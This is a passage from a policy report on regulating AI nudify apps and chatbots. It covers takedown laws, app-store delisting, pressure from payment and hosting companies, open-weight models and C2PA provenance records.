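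Platforms could also verify advertisers' identities before accepting their money, which would make new accounts more expensive to obtain. Reuters later reported that scam advertisements in Taiwan fell sharply after the government required verification, but that some of them appeared in other countries instead. A country that acts alone may therefore protect its own residents while exposing people elsewhere to more scams.

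Outsiders could count the CrushAI advertisements because Meta keeps a searchable public library of advertisements. X was fined partly for failing to maintain a usable one. Without such an archive, a regulator would have to trust the platform's own account of which advertisements it had sold.

### The risk to lawful speech

A platform may be fined for leaving up an unlawful post but usually loses very little by removing a lawful one, so critics expect platforms to remove too much. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship", while accepting that intimate images shared without consent do serious harm.

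The American Act encourages platforms to remove reported material rather than leave it up. It protects a platform from lawsuits over material it removes in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, and gives the person who posted it no way to challenge the decision. Someone could falsely claim to be the person in a consensual pornographic video, or a politician could report an embarrassing photograph. A platform that receives thousands of requests and has 48 hours to act on each may not check them closely.

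American copyright law has used removal after notice since 1998, which provides some evidence of how the approach works. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield studied a sample from 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. In a 2016 report, they found that about 4% of requests targeted the wrong material and nearly 30% were of questionable validity. However, copyright holders send many of these requests automatically, and exceptions such as parody make copyright cases harder to judge than most complaints about intimate images.

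In 2024, the Future of Free Speech, an American research group, had lawyers examine comments deleted from Facebook and YouTube in France, Germany and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments were lawful. But platforms and page owners also delete comments under their own rules, such as those against spam or abuse, so the study can't show how many deletions were due to legal pressure.

A 2024 experiment also tested what a platform does without a legal duty. Researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported half as copyright violations, and X removed all 25 within about a day. They reported the other half under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity, and X had removed none after three weeks. The test was small and covered only one platform, but the difference is hard to explain by chance. Legal liability probably leads to the quick removals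 that victims need, but also to many of the mistakes that Miers fears.

Some laws include safeguards to limit the mistakes. The DSA requires platforms to give users reasons for removing a post, consider their complaints and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement. It also bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything users post. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to consider freedom of expression and privacy when they choose safety measures. The American Act has weaker protections, mainly the signed statement of good faith. But the FTC tells platforms in its guidance to explain to people why they have not removed an image, so it evidently expects platforms to refuse some requests.

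American courts have not yet settled whether this is enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that the highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent. But those laws punished the person who published the image and did not require platforms to remove anything on request.

A mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken removal, though it can still discredit a genuine recording. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta had labelled their real photographs "Made with AI", sometimes after only minor edits. Meta then changed the label to "AI info".

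Congress could reduce false takedown requests by penalising people who knowingly make them, as copyright law does. An appeal for the person who posted the image would be harder to design. Under copyright law, a platform generally restores disputed material after about two weeks unless the complainant sues. Under the same rule, a woman who reported a fake nude would have to pay for a lawsuit, possibly against somebody anonymous abroad, to keep it offline.

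## App stores as gatekeepers for AI apps

A companion chatbot usually needs an app store to reach users on their phones. Apple runs the only store on most iPhones, and Google Play is the main one on Android phones outside China. Both companies have subsidiaries, staff and money in most rich countries. A regulator that cannot find an app's developer can therefore pressure Apple and Google instead.

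### How a store controls an app

To publish an app, a developer opens an account (Apple charges $99 a year, Google $25 once), accepts the store's contract and submits the app. Staff and software then check it against the store's rules. Each country has its own storefront, so Apple can remove an app in Germany and keep it available in France. Removal from a store, in one country or everywhere, is called delisting.

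An app store still has power over an app after approving it. The store also reviews new versions, and a delisted app gets no more updates. Subscriptions bought inside an app generally go through the store's payment system, and the store keeps up to 30% of the payment. Delisting therefore threatens most of the business of a developer with few customers elsewhere.

AI apps are harder to review than most apps because the model usually runs on a server, where the developer can change it without submitting a new version. An app that refuses to generate a nude image during review may generate one later.

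Stores can still enforce a simple rule against many developers at once. EU law requires stores to identify the traders who sell through them. In February 2025, Apple removed apps from its EU storefronts if their developers had not said whether they were traders. The analytics firm Appfigures counted more than 135,000 removals within two days. No regulator could have written to that many developers, though many of the apps were probably abandoned.

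### Berlin's notices about DeepSeek

In 2025, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, tried to use the app stores against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Her complaint was about where it sent users' data, but a regulator enforcing a rule on how chatbots behave would face the same obstacles.

Kamp took the view that EU data protection law applied to DeepSeek, even though the company had no office in the EU, because it offered Germans an app that worked in German and had a German description. On 6 May she asked DeepSeek to stop sending their data to China, meet the legal conditions for sending it, or withdraw the app from the German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these. Matussek reports in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* that Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China.

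On 27 June, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) notified Apple's and Google's Irish companies that the app was illegal content. She used Article 16 of the DSA, which lets anyone report illegal content to a platform. After a sufficiently clear notice, the platform can no longer claim it didn't know about the content. If the content is illegal and the platform leaves it up, it may lose its protection from liability. But the platform decides for itself whether it agrees with the notice.

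Google said in August that it did not intend to remove the app, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025* records that both companies had refused by the end of the year. Kamp planned to use the stores' internal complaints procedure next, and could then try out-of-court dispute settlement, which does not bind the platform either. Neither side appears to have announced anything further by early December 2026.

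The law professor Theodore Christakis thinks Kamp chose the wrong tool. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his two main objections:

- Under European regulators' own guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from users is not making a "transfer", so DeepSeek may not have broken the rule that Kamp cited.
- A notice leaves Apple and Google to judge a difficult privacy dispute. Christakis would use a binding order under Article 9 of the DSA, which a court can review, and only against companies that have no base in the EU and refuse to cooperate.

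The stores' refusal supports his second point. Kamp was asking them to take her side in a disputed legal question, and they faced no immediate penalty for saying no. But Article 9 only sets conditions for orders, so she would also have needed another law that let her issue one.

DeepSeek itself withdrew its app from the stores in Italy and South Korea. In Italy, the app disappeared from both stores in January 2025, a day after the data protection authority sent the company questions. The company denied that EU data protection law applied to it, but it later promised Italy's competition authority that it would warn users more clearly that DeepSeek's answers might be false. That promise is much closer to obeying a conduct rule than withdrawing the app was.

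In South Korea, DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to the country's privacy law. It suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025, on the regulator's advice. The regulator found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned on 28 April. South Korea was the only one of the three countries where a delisting led to changes in the service, and the developer cooperated there. Only Berlin's authority tested whether the stores would act against a developer that refused.

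### Nudify apps in the stores

Apple and Google have better grounds to act when an app breaks their own rules. Google bans apps that claim to undress people, and Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material". The Tech Transparency Project, an American research group, ran two studies to check whether the companies applied these rules.

For the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January 2026, researchers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and tried apps from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC. They uploaded AI-generated pictures of fictional, clothed women, then asked each app to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies. They used only free features, and if an app had none, they looked at the templates it advertised to paying customers.

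The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* followed in April. This time the researchers opened new accounts, entered seven search terms and tested the top ten results for each. They also recorded the advertisements they saw and the searches the stores suggested as the researchers typed.

| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps on Google Play that could undress women | 55 | 20 of 49 tested |
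| Apps on Apple's store that could do so | 47 | 18 of 46 tested |
| Lifetime downloads of the apps identified | 705 million | 483 million |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million |
| Apps that Google then removed | 31 | 7 |
| Apps that Apple then removed | 28 (27 by the researchers' count) | 15 |

The January study found 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores. Some of the 64 also appeared in the April study, so the two studies' download and revenue figures can't be added together.

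The download figures are a poor measure of how many people made fake nudes. Many of the apps were general photo editors or face-swapping tools, so the figures include people who only used them for things like putting a friend's face on a cartoon. The researchers also counted apps that would go no further than showing a woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing. The roughly 40% failure rate in the April test applies to apps found by searching for words like "deepnude", not to the stores as a whole.

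Both stores also promoted nudify apps through ads and search suggestions. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was a paid advertisement for an app that could undress women or put their faces on naked bodies. Google showed a row of sponsored apps that included one from a developer in Pakistan with a template called "AI remove clothes". When the researchers typed "AI NS", Apple suggested "image to video ai nsfw". Apple's suggestions led to nine more nudify apps and Google's to two. Across both stores, 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors.

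The researchers suggest that the stores may have been lax because they earn money from these apps. But even at the full 30% commission, the apps in the January study would have brought Apple and Google a combined $35 million over the apps' lifetimes, which is very little for companies of their size. A more likely reason is that a face-swapping app looks harmless until someone tests it with a nude picture, and testing every app this way costs money.

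The removals followed quickly after journalists and researchers supplied a list. Apple also warned other developers that their apps could be removed, much as it privately warned xAI about Grok. CNBC reported that two of the apps Apple removed in January returned after their developers submitted corrected versions.

Several small foreign developers changed their apps without any regulator contacting them, as far as the studies show. Bizo Mobile, a Polish company, released a stricter Android version of its dress-up app within days. RemakeFace, from Indonesia, and Collart, from Singapore, produced nudity in the January tests but not in the second study, although both still produced bikini pictures. A developer in Tokyo whose app used Grok to make images said he had not known it could produce "such extreme content", and tightened his settings.

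Publicity may have mattered as much as the threat of removal. Still, the pattern fits the deterrence condition. A general photo app need only improve its filter to comply, and it could lose most of its customers if it is delisted. A developer whose only product is a nudify app would have to give it up to comply, so he would do better to resubmit it from a new account under another name. The April study found many nudify apps only three months after the first round of removals.

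In May, 55 American campaign groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google over these apps, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026).

### What the law requires of stores

The EU's ban on nudify apps applies to the companies that provide and use them, not to the app stores. But Apple's and Google's stores are very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, so they are subject to its risk duties.

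China's labelling measures give app stores a more specific job. A store that reviews a new app must ask whether it generates synthetic content and, if it does, check the developer's documents on how it labels that content. The developer has to show compliance before it gets any customers, much as pharmacies had to get certified before they could advertise on Google. But the store does not check the app's later output. Google Play does not operate in mainland China, so the duty falls on Apple and on Chinese companies such as Huawei.

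In Australia, an industry code that took effect in March 2026 requires app stores to check that users are adults before letting them download apps rated 18+. Related codes require AI services that can produce sexual material to check ages themselves, and the regulator, eSafety, said it might act against stores that carry services without these checks. eSafety can also order a store to remove an app within 24 hours, but only for the most serious material, such as child abuse, and generally after someone has ignored an earlier removal notice.

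Texas went further in its App Store Accountability Act. Stores must verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads most apps (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*, 2026). The law has only a few exceptions, such as apps from emergency services, so it covers dictionaries as well as companion chatbots.

The courts have disagreed about whether this violates the First Amendment:

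- On 23 December 2025 a federal judge, Robert Pitman, blocked the law before it took effect. In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, he compared it to making every bookshop check its customers' ages at the door.
- On 4 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, let the state enforce the law while the case continued.
- On 6 July the US Supreme Court declined to intervene, in an unsigned order that gave no reasons.
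- On 4 August the appeals court heard arguments about whether an app store is more like a bookshop or a shopping mall. It seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman, according to Swift (2026), in *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law*.

There appears to have been no final decision by early December 2026, so Texas can enforce the law for now. CCIA (2026), a technology industry trade group and one of the challengers, objects that the state is controlling access to lawful information. In its *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF complains that Texas has "deputized private app-store operators".

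Other states have moved more cautiously. Utah's legislators postponed their law from May 2026 to 2027 to see how technology companies respond, Deseret News (2026) reported. Utah's attorney general also agreed that he could not enforce the amended law, so CCIA dropped its lawsuit in April, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb. That leaves enforcement to private lawsuits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts*. Alabama's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), and Louisiana and California have laws due to take effect by then.

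Under these age laws, a state doesn't have to find a developer in Shenzhen, because the app store checks users' ages. But once a parent has agreed to a download, that check has no effect on what the chatbot says to the child.

### Ways around a store

The easiest way around a delisting is to use the service's website. DeepSeek's website still worked in South Korea while its app was unavailable to new users. A nudify service that runs as a website can operate without Apple's approval, though it still needs a web host and a payment company.

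People who already have an app can usually keep using it after stores remove it. This happened with DeepSeek in South Korea and TikTok in the United States. A US law that took effect in January 2025 threatened stores with penalties of up to $5,000 per user for carrying TikTok while a Chinese company still owned it. Apple and Google removed it for almost four weeks, but people who had it on their phones soon regained access. An app that gets no updates will eventually stop working properly, but that can take months or years.

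Android phones also let people install apps directly from the web. During those four weeks, TikTok offered its Android app on its own website. In 2025 Google announced plans to require developers of apps installed this way to identify themselves as well, starting in four countries. This would make it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name.

Apple has had to allow rival stores on iPhones in the EU since March 2024. It still checks the apps they sell for fraud and malicious software, but it cannot apply its content rules. In February 2025 one of these stores listed Hot Tub, a pornography app that Apple would have refused in its own store. Apple objected publicly but could not block the app for its content. A nudify app would be illegal in the EU anyway, but if a rival store listed one, a regulator would have to deal with a smaller store that might be less willing to help than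 Apple.

Some apps in both stores run open-weight models that users download separately. Apple could remove such an app, but that would also take a lawful tool away from everyone who used it with an ordinary model.

Most people never install an app from outside the main stores, so delisting probably keeps many casual users away. It is much less effective against someone determined to get a particular service.

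### The same power in Russia

Critics of store removal object that governments can use it for censorship as easily as for safety. On the first day of Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, Apple and Google removed an app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The app showed voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. The authorities had threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. *The Washington Post* later reported that Russian agents had gone to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to get the app removed or go to prison.

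Apple and Google are easy to regulate because they have local staff, but this also makes them easy to threaten. The stores rejected a reasoned legal notice from Berlin's commissioner but complied when Russia threatened to jail employees. Democratic governments also use informal pressure. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of American immigration officers, after the US attorney general demanded it.

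Defenders of store removal reply that authoritarian governments already use the stores this way and won't stop if Germany decides not to. By Apple's count, 1,435 of the 1,474 apps it removed at governments' request in 2022 were in China, many of them unlicensed games. A democracy can at least require a published order that covers one country, gives reasons and can be appealed by the developer. This would prevent abuses like informal pressure on Apple within the democracy, but it would not have kept Navalny's app in the store, since a Russian court could have issued such an order.

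Rival stores and direct installation would protect people better against a government like Russia's, because removing an app from two stores would no longer keep it from most phones. They would also make it easier to get a nudify app that Apple and Google had removed.

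## Payment, hosting and access blocking for AI websites

A nudify website doesn't need an app store's approval, but it needs several other suppliers, some much easier to replace than others.

### What an AI website needs

Suppose a man in Belize wants to sell fake nudes. He can download an open-weight image model for free and rent computers to run it. He also needs a host, a domain name, and some way for customers to find the site, sign in and pay. The replacement times in this table are rough estimates.

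| Need | Typical supplier | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A free download such as Stable Diffusion or Flux | None, since the operator has a copy |
| Computing | A cloud company that rents out graphics chips | Hours or days |
| Hosting and delivery | Cloudflare, Vercel, Amazon | Hours or days |
| Domain name | Namecheap, GoDaddy | Minutes, though some customers won't find the new name |
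| Sign-in | Google, Apple | About a day, to set up passwords instead |
| Visitors | Search engines, social networks, paid affiliates | Weeks or months |
| Payment | Card processors, cryptocurrency companies, Telegram | Days for cryptocurrency, weeks or longer for cards |

Two surveys show how much nudify sites rely on large American companies. In July 2025 Lakatos, a researcher writing for the publication Indicator, found that 62 of 85 sites used Amazon or Cloudflare and 53 let people sign in with a Google account. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research group, covers 181 sites. Cloudflare delivered pages for 104 of them and Vercel for another 28, and 65 had bought their domain names from Namecheap. ISD saw no sign that these companies knew what the sites were doing.

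If Cloudflare and Vercel both acted, they could disrupt almost three quarters of the sites at once. But ISD expects operators to move quickly to other suppliers unless many companies act together. Some operators also run several sites, so an operator that loses one domain may already have another working.

Visitors are harder to replace. The ten most popular sites had 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026. More than half came from people who went straight to the site, about a quarter from unpaid search results, and under 4% from social networks. If search engines removed these sites from their results, the sites would therefore lose many new customers but keep their regular ones.

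The business is profitable enough to be worth rebuilding. Thred reports Indicator's estimate that the 85 sites together earned about $36 million a year. This is an outsider's estimate because the sites publish no accounts, and it excludes sales through the messaging app Telegram.

### When suppliers have withdrawn

Some suppliers have dropped nudify sites. In August 2024, after *Wired* reported that 16 of these sites used the sign-in systems of large technology companies, Apple and Discord removed the developers' access. This probably did little more than inconvenience them. In April 2026, US Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking Apple how many nudify apps it had found using its sign-in system.

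MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed for good in May 2025. In a closing notice, its operators blamed a loss of data and a "critical service provider" that had permanently ended its service. The data loss may have mattered more, because a site with a backup could have moved to another provider. Reporters had also been investigating who ran the site.

The forum Kiwi Farms, which also sued Ofcom, recovered from a much larger effort to cut off its services. In 2022, Cloudflare and several other companies stopped serving it after a campaign against harassment organised there. *No Easy Way Out*, by Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, found that the forum had outages for several weeks and that some users moved to Telegram but came back once the campaigners lost interest.

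Nudify sites also seem to have survived occasional withdrawals of service by the companies they rely on. Indicator (2025) found that visits to ten of the largest sites rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025.

### How nudify sites take payment

Sellers who advertised through spam found banks hard to replace, but nudify sites have more ways to be paid. On some of the 28 sites that ISD examined closely, customers who chose to pay by card saw an ordinary checkout page, but the payment went through a cryptocurrency company, so the customer's bank may not know what he is buying. At least four of the sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy through Apple's or Google's app store. One site with over a million visitors a month recruited people to collect money in their personal payment-app accounts and pass it on.

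It is unclear how many sites still take cards directly. ISD's software found the name of the payment company Square on 39 of the 181 sites, but ISD did not check whether payments worked. Some of the matches may also have been for square pictures rather than the company.

### Civitai and the card processors

In 2025 card processors pressured Civitai, an American site where people share image models. Many of its files are small add-ons that teach a model to draw a particular person or style. Civitai let users post lawful pornography, and some users made sexual images of real people with its models.

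On 23 April Civitai banned content showing incest, self-harm and several fetishes, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. It also stopped people from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find.

This did not satisfy Civitai's card processor. *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) warned users that they would soon be unable to pay by card, and the processor ended its service a day early. Civitai said that some payment companies considered AI sites high-risk, especially those with sexual content, even if it was lawful. It had needed the April rules even to start talks with specialist processors.

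Those processors wanted more before they would continue the talks, so Civitai banned all models and images of real people in its *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May. The ban covered harmless pictures too, such as fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU's AI Act, but neither law forbids such pictures. The company turned to cryptocurrency and bank transfers, and in July it still had no new card processor.

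Users had started copying the models before Civitai removed them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort to put them on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that at least one large model-sharing site restricts. The day after Civitai's April announcement, a large batch of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. The archive copies its models from other sites, so their creators may not have moved, although Wang and colleagues call the event a migration. In May 2026 the archive still offered 997 models that Civitai had removed.

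New uploads of restricted models to Civitai itself barely fell, from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May. But the ban on real people began late in May, and only about 4% of the models in the study depicted real people, so the small drop doesn't show that the ban failed.

The payment processors made Civitai change its rules twice in a month, without a court order or a hearing. Civitai lost a lot of lawful content and still couldn't accept card payments. The banned models became less convenient to find, but nobody seems to have measured how many people stopped looking for them.

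### Australia's action against nudify services

In September 2025 Australia's regulator, eSafety, formally warned a British company that ran some of the world's most visited nudify services. Australians visited them about 100,000 times a month, and pupils had used them to make sexual images of classmates. eSafety found that the company had not taken the steps against child abuse material that an Australian industry standard requires. Late that year, eSafety announced that the company had since withdrawn the services from Australia.

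eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*, from June 2026, reports that the withdrawn services returned under new owners with age checks, which was apparently enough to satisfy the rules. The Australian government promised a ban on nudify services in September 2025, but until it takes effect, a site that keeps out children can go on serving adults.

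In May 2026 eSafety gave another popular nudify service 14 days to add age checks. The service and two associated ones blocked Australian users instead. According to eSafety, the seven most used nudify services had by then either withdrawn or taken steps to comply. eSafety could have sought penalties of up to A$49.5 million. It might have struggled to collect them abroad, but it could also have ordered search engines to delist the sites.

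These are good results for a few formal letters. But eSafety does not name the services, so outsiders can't check whether they stay away. It also has not reported how many users moved to smaller sites.

eSafety also put pressure on Hugging Face, because Australians had downloaded models there and used them to make child abuse material. Hugging Face changed its terms, worldwide as far as the announcement shows. People who upload models must now take steps to prevent the models from being used for such material or for terrorist propaganda. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does nothing, eSafety can seek penalties against it. The new terms don't cover sexual images of adults, which most of the models from Civitai were for.

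### Business disruption measures in Britain

When a site refuses to comply, Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom ask a court to make other companies act. A service restriction order, under section 144, requires companies that support the site, such as payment companies, advertising firms or search engines, to stop doing so. An access restriction order, under section 146, requires internet providers or app stores to block British users' access to the site.

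Ofcom must show that the site has broken a duty under the Act and is still breaking it. Normally the site must also have ignored a formal decision, or be likely to ignore one, though Ofcom can apply earlier if the risk of harm is serious enough. For an access restriction order, Ofcom must also show that cutting the site off from its suppliers has not prevented significant harm, or probably would not. The court then decides whether the order is proportionate. It must consider the rights of the site, its British users and the companies that would carry out the order.

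A nudify site with no age checks could meet this test, but it might not if it added them, because these orders enforce only the Online Safety Act. Supplying a nudify tool is a crime under a separate law, the Crime and Policing Act.

Ofcom does not appear to have obtained an order by early December 2026. In January, while it was investigating X over Grok, its officials said they would first have to clear a "high bar" (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*). Linklaters (2026) reports that in May Ofcom was preparing an application against a suicide forum it had fined £950,000. The forum then blocked most British users. In July Ofcom said it could take no further legal action, although people could still reach the forum through a VPN (Bennett, 2026, *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*). The threat of an order probably influenced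 the forum, but the forum could lift the block at any time, and Ofcom would then have to start again.

### The changes Ofcom wants

In his October letter to the House of Lords committee, Griffiths suggested several changes to the law:

- **Pre-emptive orders.** Ofcom could act against a site that has geoblocked Britain or gone offline but could easily return.
- **Orders for unpaid fines.** A court could disrupt a site that obeys the rules but has not paid.
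- **Easier interim orders.** Ofcom would need grounds to suspect a breach, plus urgency and a risk of serious harm. At present it needs nearly as much evidence as for a full order.
- **Dynamic orders.** Ofcom could extend an order to mirror sites, which copy a blocked site's content or branding, without going back to court.
- **Urgent instructions.** Ofcom could order a provider to act while it investigates, without asking a court first.

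The case for dynamic orders is strong because an operator can register a new domain in minutes. English courts already allow something similar in copyright cases. Since 2017, the Premier League has been able to have internet providers block new sources of pirated football during matches. But a pirated match is easier to recognise than a copied forum. If Ofcom alone decides that a new forum is a copy of an old one, it could block a lawful site that no judge has reviewed.

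Pre-emptive orders could also backfire. If Ofcom could still get an order against a foreign site that had geoblocked Britain, sites would have less reason to geoblock voluntarily.

Orders for unpaid fines would work on only some of the companies that owe money. Kick Online added age checks and kept its British customers, so it would have customers to lose. A site that has already shut out British users would lose almost nothing from a British block. A foreign site that ignored a fine could ignore an urgent instruction just as easily.

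Smith (2026) objects more broadly to complaints that Ofcom is too slow. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, he argues that because the Act gives a regulator wide discretion, it must also include safeguards, and these take time. On that view, some of the delay Ofcom wants to remove protects lawful sites from its mistakes.

### Geoblocking by AI services

A website can block visitors from a country by checking each visitor's IP address against a database of locations. In July 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, blocked Britain rather than bear the cost of complying with the Online Safety Act, so hobbyists who used the site lawfully lost access too.

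Most established pornography sites have complied instead. By the end of January 2026, 77 of the top 100 had age checks and seven had blocked visitors from Britain, according to Ofcom (2026). Nudify sites complied much less often. Of ISD's 181 sites, 163 were open to British visitors on 1 April, and only two of those checked ages properly. Some of the others were general image editors, which may not have the same duties, but the gap is still very large.

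Ofcom has since had some success contacting services directly. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that in autumn 2026 Ofcom approached 25 adult and messaging services that it considered high-risk for intimate images. Several blocked British users, and several others began adopting a system that recognises images victims have reported.

The best evidence on how people get around an AI service's geoblock comes from Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing their data. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians' use of tools for bypassing blocks rose significantly. OpenAI restored access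 about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age question.

Programmers are unusually good at avoiding blocks, so other people may have found them harder to avoid. In Britain, daily use of VPN apps roughly doubled after age checks for pornography began in July 2025, then fell partway back, according to Ofcom. These figures don't show what people used the apps for.

### A model that someone runs at home

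A man who has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't need any of the suppliers in the table. He can add a file that lets the model reproduce a particular woman's face, then make sexual images of her offline on his own computer.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) show in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that this is already common in some places. They collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make fake nudes, and identified 24,105 sexual images and videos. More than half showed people who were not celebrities. Detection software attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family of models and two thirds of the videos to a model called Wan. Both are open-weight. The board probably overstates how much of this material people make at home, because it attracts technically minded hobbyists, while nudify websites have tens of millions of visitors a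 month.

Many of the people who make these images don't charge for them. ISD found that other users call them "wizards", and that some do it for the admiration.

Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that the EU has little hold over developers who give such models away, and points out that Europeans can easily download models that Meta chose not to release in the EU. But the companies behind the models on the 4chan board are not especially hard to reach. Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, is in London. Alibaba, which makes Wan, also owns the online shop AliExpress and has a large business in Europe.

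Neither company can recall the files, so a regulator would have to press for safer future releases. Even then, people can undo some safeguards. Wan's developers say they removed inappropriate material from its training data, but users then trained it to make pornography.

Regulators can still put pressure on the sites that host models. Almost all the sexual models shared on the 4chan board came through one archive, and 63% of the models there had been deleted from their original site at least once. Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication. But Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to only 424 accounts on Hugging Face, which could remove the files and recognise exact copies, although the files' owners could move them elsewhere. Finding the files takes some effort because about 80% of the collections had no useful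 description.

The law can also apply to the person who makes the image. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to, even if nobody shares it. Police will rarely learn of an image that stays on one computer, but prosecuting a few people who post images might have a noticeable effect, because a small group makes much of the material. The most prolific person on the 4chan board posted 780 items. British police would probably need American help to identify him, but publishing such images is a crime in the United States too.

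If the image reaches a large social network, the victim can demand its removal without knowing which model made it. But Cui and colleagues found that fakes of people who aren't famous rarely left the thread where they first appeared. Many victims will therefore never see the image, and no large platform will be asked to remove it.

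## How C2PA provenance records work

A platform may be able to find out where a fake picture came from by reading a record in the file, even when a regulator can't reach the person who made it. The leading standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members, including Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA calls each signed record a manifest, and apps show manifests to users as Content Credentials. A platform in Portugal can check the manifest of a picture from Brazil without help from anyone in Brazil.

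### From the image generator to the viewer

Suppose a man uses a commercial image generator to make a picture of a flooded street in Lagos. When the generator saves the picture, it also saves a record called a manifest, which contains statements about the picture known as assertions. Every manifest needs at least two assertions, according to a paper in which C2PA (2025) answers common criticisms. One lists actions, in this case that the generator created the picture, and can identify the source as an AI model. The other contains a hash, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

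The generator then lists the assertions in a document called a claim and signs it. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. A certificate identifies the key's holder, much as a website's certificate does. The generator can also get a trusted timestamp from an outside service. Finally, the generator puts the assertions, claim and signature into the image file.

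When a woman in Lisbon opens the picture in an app that reads manifests, the app makes three checks:

1. It uses the public key to confirm that nobody has altered the claim since the generator signed it.
2. It computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.
3. It looks for the organisation that issued the certificate on C2PA's trust list.

If the picture passes, she sees an icon and can read that an AI tool made it. The trust list is necessary because anyone can create a certificate, including one in the name of a news agency. The official list is fairly new, and C2PA stopped adding to an older interim list on 1 January 2026.

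### What an edit does to the record

If someone crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program checks the original manifest and stores it inside a new one, along with the result of the check. It then signs the new manifest. The woman in Lisbon can see that the picture came from the AI generator and was later cropped. But she has to rely on the program's check of the original, because the new file normally doesn't contain the uncropped picture.

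| What someone does to the picture | What the viewer's app finds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A valid manifest that identifies the AI generator |
| Crops it in a program that supports C2PA | A valid manifest for the crop, with the original manifest inside |
| Crops it in another program | A hash that doesn't match, or no manifest if the program removed it |
| Takes a screenshot | No manifest |
| Takes a screenshot and signs it with a C2PA program | A valid manifest, possibly with no mention of AI |

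The chain can sometimes be repaired after an unrecorded edit. According to C2PA's explainer, if the person who cropped the picture in a program without C2PA support later opens it in one that has it, the new signer also vouches for the crop.

### What a valid manifest proves

A valid manifest proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, except possibly in parts the signer left out of the hash. The signer is usually a program or device, and the core standard does not cover the identity of the person using it.

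A valid manifest does not prove that the content is true. A newspaper can sign a staged photograph, and a camera can sign a photograph of a screen. In 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. A signer may also leave out any mention of AI, so a valid manifest can contradict a watermark in the same picture. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends checking both together.

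### Recovering a record that someone has removed

C2PA addresses lost manifests by keeping copies in an online database and using a watermark or fingerprint to find the right one.

A watermark for this purpose is a hidden signal in the picture that carries an identifying number. A fingerprint is a code computed from the picture's appearance. Unlike the hash in a manifest, it should stay the same after small changes, so software can match a compressed copy to the original.

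| Method | What it adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | A detailed history and an exact check of the file | Anyone can remove it |
| Watermark | It usually survives compression and changes of format | The generator has to add it, detection can fail, and skilled attackers can remove or forge it |
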